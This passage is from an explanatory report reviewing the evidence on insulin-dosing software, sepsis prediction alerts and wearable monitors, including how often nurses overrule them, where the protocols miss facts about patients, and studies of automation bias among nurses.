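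A newer trial compared software with specialists, which is a harder test. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses chosen by a machine-learning program or by physicians. Patients received the insulin by injection under the skin, as most ward patients do. The physicians were senior endocrinologists and the comparison lasted five days, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the physicians. The difference could be due to chance, but the program met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than the physicians. A ward nurse departing from such a program's dose on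 instinct alone would need to be better at dosing than these specialists.

### How often nurses overrule, and why

Two smaller studies recorded how often nurses overruled an insulin program. *Glucose control in intensive care* (Amrein, Kachel and colleagues, 2014) tested Space GlucoseControl, a set of linked pumps with a built-in dosing program, in 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* (Penning, Le Compte and colleagues, 2012) tested another program in nine patients in Liège, for up to 24 hours each.

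| Program | Patients | Recommendations | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC-Insulin | 777 | about 20,900 | 387 (1.8%) |
| Space GlucoseControl | 40 | 3,285 | 59 (1.8%) |
| STAR-Liège | 9 | 91 | 23 (25%) |

Penning and colleagues report an overrule rate of 12%, but they divided the 23 overrules by the 194 hours of treatment. The program made 91 recommendations, so the rate was about 25%. Two of the nine patients accounted for 14 of the overrules.

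The Liège nurses had little time to get used to the program, which had just moved to longer gaps between tests. Penning and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, and note that nurses hesitated to give more than 3 units of insulin an hour. When the program recommended 6 units an hour for three hours, one nurse gave 3 units an hour for two hours. But nurses also gave a little insulin five times when the program had recommended none. They seem to have adjusted unusual doses, both high and low, toward the doses they were used to giving. Glucose control was looser under the hospital's usual care in the day before the trial, so Penning and colleagues doubt that overriding the program helped.

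Space GlucoseControl made it easier for nurses to follow its suggestions. Once the nurse confirmed a dose, the system set the pump automatically, and it detected changes in tube or intravenous feeding without anyone typing them in. Nurses in Graz practiced one-on-one with virtual patients beforehand. When they overruled the program, they lowered the dose in 54 of 59 cases, often because they felt uneasy about the suggested dose.

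A low override rate does not prove that nurses trust a program. In Graz, 21 of the 33 nurses who returned a questionnaire said they trusted the system completely, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich, yet the two hospitals overruled it at similar rates. One explanation is that a dedicated study nurse ran the device in Zurich during the day. The rate can also leave out larger departures. In LOGIC-2, staff left the software unused for more than eight hours in 80 patients, about one in ten, and the 1.8% override rate does not include those hours.

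In the one case of severe hypoglycemia in Amrein and colleagues' study, a nurse followed the program's dosing advice too closely but did not enter a reading the program needed. The patient's glucose was 117 mg/dL, and the program advised continuing 6.4 units of insulin an hour and testing again in four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and tested after 90 minutes. Glucose had fallen to 81 mg/dL, but the nurse left the infusion running and did not enter the result. At four hours it was 38 mg/dL. Amrein and colleagues, two of whom worked for the system's manufacturer, think the program would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin with the new reading. Either acting on the worry or entering the reading would probably have protected the patient.

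Outdated readings are a common reason a good protocol fails, because the program calculates the dose from the last reading it received. When a nurse has clinical doubts about a calculated dose, the best first response is often to measure again, enter the result and see whether the recommendation changes. The nurse can pause the infusion meanwhile if the patient looks unsafe.

### From "binding" to "guiding"

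Sometimes the written rules need to change. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* (Alm-Kruse, Bull and Laake, 2008) describes a unit in Oslo that introduced a pocket-sized paper algorithm in 2006. Until then, nurses had adjusted insulin without a protocol, aiming for blood glucose of roughly 70–145 mg/dL. They deliberately kept patients near the upper end to avoid severe hypoglycemia. The algorithm lowered the target to about 80–110 mg/dL.

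The share of readings inside the new target rose from 33% to 45.8%. But the share of patients with at least one severe low rose from 2.4% to 8.9%, or from 12 patients to 40. The unit also went from 750 samples a month to 2,038, which probably uncovered some lows that nurses would previously have missed. More frequent testing can't easily explain the whole increase, because severe lows also became more common as a share of all readings.

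Alm-Kruse and colleagues traced part of the problem to two rules. One allowed four hours between tests after a normal reading, which proved too long. The other treated a fall in glucose as a warning only if the level had dropped by half since the last test. With frequent tests, glucose could fall quickly in several smaller steps without counting as a warning.

The unit responded by advising no more than two hours between tests unless glucose was truly stable, and by encouraging nurses to compare the algorithm with their own assessment. The article describes this as a change in the algorithm's status from "binding" to "guiding". Alm-Kruse and colleagues did not report whether severe lows then became rarer. The shorter interval addressed a specific fault and seems likely to have helped. The case for giving nurses more discretion is weaker, because the overrides in LOGIC-2 and Liège suggest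 that discretion does not reliably improve the dose.

### A good dose toward a poor target

All of these comparisons assume the target range is correct. If it is wrong, a nurse who follows the protocol well will more reliably bring patients to the wrong level.

The NICE-SUGAR trial, published as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), randomly assigned 6,104 adults in intensive care to a tight blood glucose target of 81–108 mg/dL or a conventional target of 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group died, compared with 24.9% of the conventional group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycemia affected 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% under conventional control.

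These results suggest that the Oslo nurses who kept glucose high in the range were closer to the safer policy than the algorithm that replaced their habits. In LOGIC-2, an average of 150 mg/dL in Amsterdam counted as poor control, but it would have been well within NICE-SUGAR's conventional target. Much of the software's advantage in LOGIC-2 was in reaching a range that may not have been worth aiming for.

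Supporters of tight control reasonably replied that an unreliable insulin protocol, rather than the target itself, might have caused the severe lows in the trial. If so, better software might keep the benefit of tight control and remove the harm. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the protocol for the later TGC-Fast trial, describes a test of this idea. Researchers at Leuven and other hospitals used the LOGIC-Insulin software to keep one group's glucose at 80–110 mg/dL. In the other group, nurses started insulin only when glucose went above 215 mg/dL, and then aimed for 180–215.

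Jan Gunst and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023. Among 9,230 patients, severe hypoglycemia occurred in 1.0% with tight control and 0.7% with liberal control, so the software avoided most of the lows seen in NICE-SUGAR. But 10.5% of the tight-control group and 10.1% of the liberal group died within 90 days, a difference that could easily be chance, and tight control did not shorten the time patients needed intensive care. Executing tight control well seems to have removed the harm without producing the hoped-for benefit.

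Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, pooled individual records of about 14,000 patients from earlier trials and reached a similar conclusion. Under intensive control, 27.3% of patients died, compared with 26.8% under conventional control, and the risk of severe hypoglycemia was more than three times as high with intensive control. They found no subgroup that benefited from it.

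A nurse who suspects that a blood sugar target is too low should ask the prescriber to change it. If the nurse instead gives less insulin than recommended at each dose, the next nurse and the program will still use the old target, and the program may respond to the higher readings by recommending even more insulin. The patient's priorities also matter in setting the target, since tight control can mean extra blood tests.

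### What happened when nurses acted on sepsis alerts

Few researchers have measured whether sepsis alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning systems and found that only three measured what happened in care as well as accuracy.

One of the three is especially relevant to nurses because they received the alert. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using in December 2022. Every hour it estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, unless it marked an unfamiliar case as indeterminate. If the risk was high, an alert with the main reasons for the score appeared when the nurse opened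 the chart. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that the nurse would notify a physician immediately.

There were about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a physician in a little over half of them and left about 5.9% unanswered. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial about the study, treat the 5.9% as the share of alerts that nurses dismissed. This understates how often nurses disagreed, because those who answered that there was no suspected infection had also rejected the suggestion, after some thought.

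The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. Completion of the sepsis bundle rose to 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%. Patients were more likely to get antibiotics and the full 30 mL/kg of fluid on time. In-hospital mortality was 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4%. Boussina and colleagues estimate that this difference amounts to 22 additional survivors.

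The "expected" figure is a statistical model's estimate of how many patients would have died without COMPOSER, based on earlier trends, the season, patients' age and illness, and other factors. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the before-and-after drop was 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the 1.9-point benefit depends on the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the months after the launch were mostly winter and spring, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the plausible range for the benefit is wide, from 0.3 to 3.5 points.

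Mortality fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, an urban safety-net hospital that serves many patients with few other options. It did not change significantly at the other, which treats more complex cases. Kwong and colleagues suggest that patients at the second hospital may have been too ill for earlier treatment to make enough difference. They also point out that staff knew they were being observed, so they might respond less diligently later.

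The alerts may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can make both more likely. If the alerts led physicians to test and treat some milder cases, adding those patients to the sepsis group would lower its death rate even if nobody's outcome improved. The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 after it. Winter infections could explain the rise, and the patients' average severity did not change, so this concern casts doubt on the result but does not refute it.

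Boussina and colleagues suggest that the nurses' calls to physicians are a likely mechanism. For an 80-year-old man with a moderate burden of other illness, their analysis predicts that antibiotics would start 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse saw no infection. Some of this gap must reflect the nurses' good judgment, because they would call more often about patients who looked infected and who would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

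The largest gap in the evidence is that Boussina and colleagues did not measure whether COMPOSER's false alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics or fluid. In earlier testing at the same sensitivity, only about 20% of its alerts were correct. If that rate held, roughly 190 of the 235 monthly alerts were false. A false alert can harm someone with a weak heart if it leads to nearly two liters of fluid rather than a few minutes of examination.

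The evidence for TREWS, another learned model, comes from many more patients but has a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and that the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to act quickly or slowly. They may have been slower with patients whose sepsis was harder to recognize, or on shifts when the unit was overstretched, and either could raise mortality.

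### Randomized and recent evidence on sepsis alerts

Randomized studies avoid that problem, and the 2026 review describes two. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The pharmacist's involvement may account for part of the improvement. In the other, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

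The best evidence on deaths comes from a much simpler alert. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the design of the SCREEN trial, in which 45 hospital wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order. Until then, the computer recorded each ward's alerts without showing them to anyone. The alert used qSOFA, a fixed rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. Each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

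Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that, among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. But patients were also more likely to start dialysis and to develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. This is stronger evidence than the COMPOSER study because the alert was introduced in random order and the researchers counted all ward patients, including those without sepsis. The results also suggest that a prompt, shared response may matter more than a sophisticated prediction.

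A Korean study published in 2026, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found a similar pattern with a machine-learning model that several hospitals introduced in stages. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.66% of patients died in hospital with the system and 9.82% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 22% lower with the system. Yet across all patients with alerts, patients received stronger antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner on average, and that difference could be due to chance. If the system did save lives, faster antibiotics may not have been the main reason.

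Kshatri's *From AUC to Action* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency department studies (19,580 patients) in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it speeds up appropriate care without increasing overtreatment, which few hospitals can yet show.

Together, these studies give nurses strong reason to respond promptly to a sepsis alert by examining the patient and telling a prescriber, even when the patient looks fairly well. They give less support for starting every step of the bundle automatically, because in San Diego the nurse first judged whether infection was likely, and in the SCREEN trial a physician also had to respond. The nurse caring for the man with the chest infection should call the prescriber within minutes, and can ask on the same call whether 1,800 mL is too much for him.

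The evidence for following the protocol also comes mainly from patients whose treatment aimed at survival. COMPOSER's alert did not appear for patients receiving comfort-focused care, and the study excluded 123 people who had moved to such care before sepsis began. TGC-Fast enrolled only patients with no limits on treatment, and LOGIC-2 stopped the insulin protocol when palliative care started. A lower death rate in these groups is not evidence that the protocol would help someone who has already declined it.

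## What do protocols miss about a patient's condition?

A sepsis protocol can lower deaths across thousands of patients and still be wrong for a particular patient. In the best-known case of a nurse refusing such a protocol, an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, expected nurses to start treatment as soon as the computer flagged a new patient.

### Adam Hart's refusal

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's system. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told Hart to put the woman in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluid. When he examined her, he saw that she had a dialysis catheter, a tube that connects a patient with failing kidneys to a blood-cleaning machine. Hart warned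 that her body could not clear a large volume of fluid and that the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much volume.

The hospital's spokesperson would not discuss the case, but said the hospital regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

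Some details of the case are uncertain. In an earlier Associated Press account, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of intravenous fluid, with no mention of dopamine. The two versions may be compatible, since dopamine is also given as a slow drip, but nobody has published the chart. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown, so the alert could have come from a learned model or a fixed rule. Neither news report says whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared afterward. She may well have had it, because bacteria often enter the blood through dialysis catheters. If she did, the alert was right and the dispute was only about the fluid.

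Hart believed the fluid could have caused a life-threatening complication. This is possible in principle, because a patient who makes little or no urine cannot get rid of the excess. But research does not show that it usually happens. According to *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, no prospective study has examined fluid resuscitation specifically in dialysis patients. Several retrospective studies of dialysis patients with sepsis found that those who received more fluid were no more likely to need a breathing tube or to die. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, offers an explanation: sepsis widens the blood vessels, which makes room for extra fluid even in people with kidney or heart failure.

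These studies do not prove that the full dose was safe for Hart's patient. Clinicians chose how much fluid each person received, and they probably gave the most to those who looked able to tolerate it. Hart had a sound reason to stop and get a physician's decision, though it is unknown whether he prevented an injury.

The case also reached the public because a nurse objected and a physician took his side. A nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert is unlikely to call a reporter, and may never learn of the mistake if the patient gets worse on a later shift. The AI Incident Database added Hart's case after Scientific American published it, and used the article's date because it had none for the event. Such stories are more useful for showing how a protocol can go wrong, so that hospitals can check their own for the same fault, than for estimating how often alerts mislead nurses or how often nurses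 are wrong to refuse.

### Facts missing from the record

Software can use only what someone has charted or a device has transmitted. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies health care algorithms, told Scientific American that the models mostly analyze electronic records, which leave out details like how patients answer questions and how they walk.

Protocols miss the most when a patient has just arrived. An ambulance crew or a daughter may know that the patient is on dialysis before anyone at the hospital has recorded it. If a man with a chest infection has always had his blood tests at another hospital, his high creatinine will look like new organ damage even if it has been high for years.

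It is unclear whether the hospital's record already showed that Hart's patient was on dialysis. If it didn't, a nurse could correct the problem for that patient by charting the dialysis and telling the prescriber. If it did, and the protocol called for the same fluid anyway, the instruction would be repeated for the next dialysis patient until the hospital rewrote the rule.

### Signs the device does not measure

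In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began trying out the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, on patients in its bone marrow transplant and cancer services. The manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced that the device would record each patient's heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature up to 1,440 times a day, and that software would notify staff of significant changes. The health system's chief executive said he wanted to interrupt a patient's recovery only when the trends called for it.

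Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were frequent and vague, indicating only that vital signs had changed. She often followed them up and found nothing. She said that when nurses asked what the device was for, managers told them it could help detect hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early. Patients on her floor were at particular risk of this kind of stroke.

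The early signs of a stroke can include slurred speech, loss of balance and difficulty waking the patient. The BioButton measured none of these, so more frequent readings would not have detected them. Heart rate, breathing and temperature may change too, but Beebe said these would be late signs of a stroke, when "you'd be kind of dying." A nurse watching for a stroke would still have to wake the patient and listen to them speak, even if the readings were steady.

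The stroke claim comes from Beebe's account. The announcement from the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense, mentions vital-sign trends and possible deterioration, but not stroke. The company's product page, *In-Facility Patient Monitoring*, also lists activity level among the measurements, but this may not distinguish a sleeping patient from one who cannot be roused, since both may lie still.

UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says the pilot showed that nurses were noticing trouble much faster in the sickest patients. The hospital says only that it tested the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

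Other hospitals have been happier with it. Advisory Board (2024) quotes Sarah Pletcher, a vice president at Houston Methodist, who said patients were doing better because staff no longer had to wait for the bedside team to notice a problem. Nurses and technicians at her hospital review the data in a central monitoring center, which may spare bedside nurses some of the vague alerts Beebe described. But Pletcher works for a paying customer, and neither her statement nor Beebe's is a controlled comparison.

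### Data that arrives too late

Even when the right fact gets into the record, it may get there after the nurse needed it. The clearest evidence concerns Epic's first sepsis model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

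In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model based on about 38,000 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had it. The model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

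Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic also pointed out that the model might have caught 183 patients whom clinicians missed. The researchers had presented this number as a weakness because it was only 7% of the patients with sepsis. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

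A later Michigan study examined when the model's good predictions came. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 hospitalized adults:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect that the model's scores reflected clinicians' own suspicions. When a physician thinks a patient may be septic, they order cultures and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, and the score rises. The nurse may then take an alert as independent confirmation when it partly reflects a colleague's suspicion.

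Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they measured performance before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. So Epic seems to have fixed much of the problem.

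However, Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four systems met the criteria before that point. When a patient has just arrived by ambulance, there may be no alert only because the blood count is not back yet.

A poor predictor can still be useful if people respond well to it. In the randomized trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, antibiotics began about 40 minutes sooner with alerts from Epic's model. The project team says in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* that it ended the trial after five months because withholding the alerts had come to seem unethical. Stopping a trial early because of good results tends to exaggerate the benefit. The team gives much of the credit to the people and the process, including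 the pharmacists who received the alerts. Epic's nursing director, Emily Barey, similarly told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the warning system is "only the first step."

### A model trained on other patients

A model reflects the patients whose records it was trained on, and the same readings may mean something else in a hospital with different patients. A fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count stand out on a general ward but are routine on a cancer ward, where both the disease and its treatment can cause them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which Epic's first model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other illnesses.

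Epic responded by letting each hospital adjust the second version using its own past records. Wong and colleagues found that the second version beat the first at all four health systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It performed worse at the two systems made up only of specialist referral centers than at the other two. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to fire at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory, so a nurse who moved from one to the other could not assume that a score of 30 meant the same thing at both.

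Two other groups tested the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local records at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used it at the nearby Tufts hospitals without adjusting it locally.

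| Evaluation | Version | Encounters | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 2021 | First | 38,455 | 33% | about 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, adjusted at each site | 227,091 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 198,494 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not adjusted | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |

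The groups used different thresholds, and the Michigan study also used a different definition of sepsis, so the rows are not a strict ranking. They still show that the second version catches far more cases, although most of its alerts remain false. This high share of false alerts is partly unavoidable when only about 3% of patients have sepsis.

Performance also varied within a hospital. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting sepsis within eight hours in the emergency department, but 0.76 in intensive care, where many patients have abnormal readings for other reasons. At Tufts, among patients who never developed sepsis, the model would have flagged about a third of hospital stays by those over 69 but under 1% of stays by those younger than 34. An alert on an 80-year-old man is therefore weak evidence by itself, although older patients do develop sepsis more often.

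The figures in the table measure whether a flagged patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but a nurse looking at an alert wants to know whether the patient is becoming septic now. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% of the positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alarms for every true one. That probably overstates how many alerts a nurse would see, because hospitals usually silence repeats.

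When the Tufts researchers simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts. Northern Light Health's 48-hour pause after a nurse clears its simpler alert could have a similar effect. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert in the morning and the patient develops sepsis that night, staff may have to notice it without an alert.

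A model can stay accurate when it moves to a new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another system, Summa Health, and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 across 205,005 encounters. Hospitals should test a model from elsewhere on local patients before nurses have to act on it.

Epic makes a fair complaint about how critics use older evidence on its sepsis model. In April 2026, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported on a pooled analysis that put the model's AUROC at 0.65. Epic responded that most of the underlying studies concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to the validation by Wong and colleagues. As of August 2025, however, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals,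 used the second. A nurse who has read that "the Epic model" is good or bad needs to find out which version the hospital uses.

### A protocol written for the average patient

Even a perfect prediction would not have settled Hart's argument with the charge nurse, because the protocol set the dose. That dose, 30 mL/kg, adjusts only for weight, and the evidence for it is weaker than such a precise figure suggests. According to the *ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients*, it came mainly from observational data, and the right volume varies considerably with the patient's condition and the setting.

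The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines had no separate fluid advice for people with kidney or heart failure. Clinicians made their own exceptions, and the 2026 review of fluid resuscitation reports that these patients often received less than 30 mL/kg. The campaign's 2026 update allows more judgment after the first 30 mL/kg, but Hart objected to the first 30 mL/kg itself. According to Guideline Central's *Mar 2026 SCCM/ESICM Sepsis Guideline Spotlight* (2026), clinicians may choose a liberal or a restrictive approach for patients who still have poor circulation after that initial volume.

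ACDIS's *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns* explains that Medicare's SEP-1 measure required the full volume of fluid until CMS revised the manual for 2022, after many providers warned that so much fluid could harm patients with heart or kidney failure. The exception that CMS added sets no minimum volume, according to Quality Reporting Center. Hart's encounter could have happened before or after the change.

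An exception works only if it reaches the person giving the fluid. Medicare's exception depends on a prescriber. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* describes a practical way to record it, in which the prescriber enters the amount of fluid, answers whether it equals 30 mL/kg, and selects a reason from a menu if it does not. A nurse who follows a standing order before any prescriber has seen the patient does not have that menu. A hospital could add an instruction to the standing order for the nurse to call before giving fluid to anyone on dialysis.

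Making more exceptions is not always safer. If nurses learned to withhold fluid from every dialysis patient, some people in septic shock would get too little, and nothing in the retrospective studies suggests that would help them. Hart's patient needed a prescriber to assess her and choose a treatment, and one did.

Software can also offer clinicians too few answers. In July 2026 Connect Care, Alberta's provincial record system, redesigned a sepsis alert for emergency prescribers because it was firing inappropriately and clinicians were habitually dismissing it. *ED/UCC Adult Sepsis OPA Improvements* (2026) lists the two documentation options that remain: "Sepsis not suspected" and "Patient is palliative/comfort care." The first is a clinical reason to depart from the protocol, and the second concerns the goals of care. Neither would describe a woman who may well have sepsis, wants treatment,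 and cannot safely receive the usual amount of fluid.

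## Can nurses tell when the AI is wrong?

Adam Hart could see a dialysis catheter, which gave him a specific reason to doubt the protocol. A wrong risk score rarely comes with such an obvious clue. The nurse sees a number and a chart of readings that may or may not support it. When hospitals say software only supports a nurse's judgment, they assume the nurse will notice when the software is wrong.

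### The Ohio State experiment

Three engineering researchers at Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, tested this assumption in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They give their own account of it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to imagine that they were monitoring patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated, on a scale up to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. Every case came with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts such as age. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

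- nothing;
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure changes in how well participants distinguished patients heading for an emergency from those who were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for the first group and 4 for the second, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, and after a 120% decline participants would be slightly more concerned about the stable patients than the ones in danger. The percentages are not rates of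 wrong treatment. They describe the effects of the best and worst AI predictions rather than a typical shift, so a tool that is seldom badly wrong could still help on average.

Adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference to whether participants recognized a bad prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away." Participants followed the prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and hurting when it was wrong. This may be because highlighting some readings draws attention away from others.

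The sample limits how far the results apply to working nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and they took part through a course activity. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how licensed nurses would generally respond. Students may be easier to mislead. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 points among all participants. The Ohio State participants also had no patient to examine, whereas a ward nurse who doubts a score can go to the bedside if there is time.

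### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. With the man who has a chest infection, a nurse could make the first error by attributing his fast pulse to sepsis even after hearing about the inhaler, and the second by leaving him alone because his risk score was low, although he was plainly getting worse.

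A nurse can follow a tool that turns out to be wrong without being biased. If a calculator is right 98 times in 100 and the nurse cannot check it, following it is sensible even though the nurse will be wrong the other two times. The Ohio State result is more worrying because the contrary evidence was on the same screen as the prediction.

It is also surprising, because nurses and the algorithm had different strengths. Participants working alone easily judged some cases that the algorithm got wrong, so nurses using the algorithm should have done better than either did separately. But combining two judgments can correct errors only if the judgments are independent, and participants who had seen a misleading prediction misjudged even the cases that others found easy without AI. The Ohio State researchers think that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants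 could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They found no sign that participants were lazy or consciously left the decision to the algorithm.

Qualified nurses do somewhat better in other experiments, though not well enough to be a dependable check. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues showed photographs of chronic wounds to 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany and asked whether the skin at the wound's edge was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). Six photographs each came with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants to expect this. Nurses agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with about 38%, counting an "unsure" answer as half an agreement. Training made a larger difference, with 29% agreement among people with certified wound-care training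 and 46% among those without it, while age had no effect.

The same group reached a similar conclusion in a later paper on 223 physicians and nurses, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026). Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, and wrong advice lowered accuracy. Overall, introducing the AI had no clear effect compared with working alone. The two papers probably share many participants, so the later one should not count as independent confirmation.

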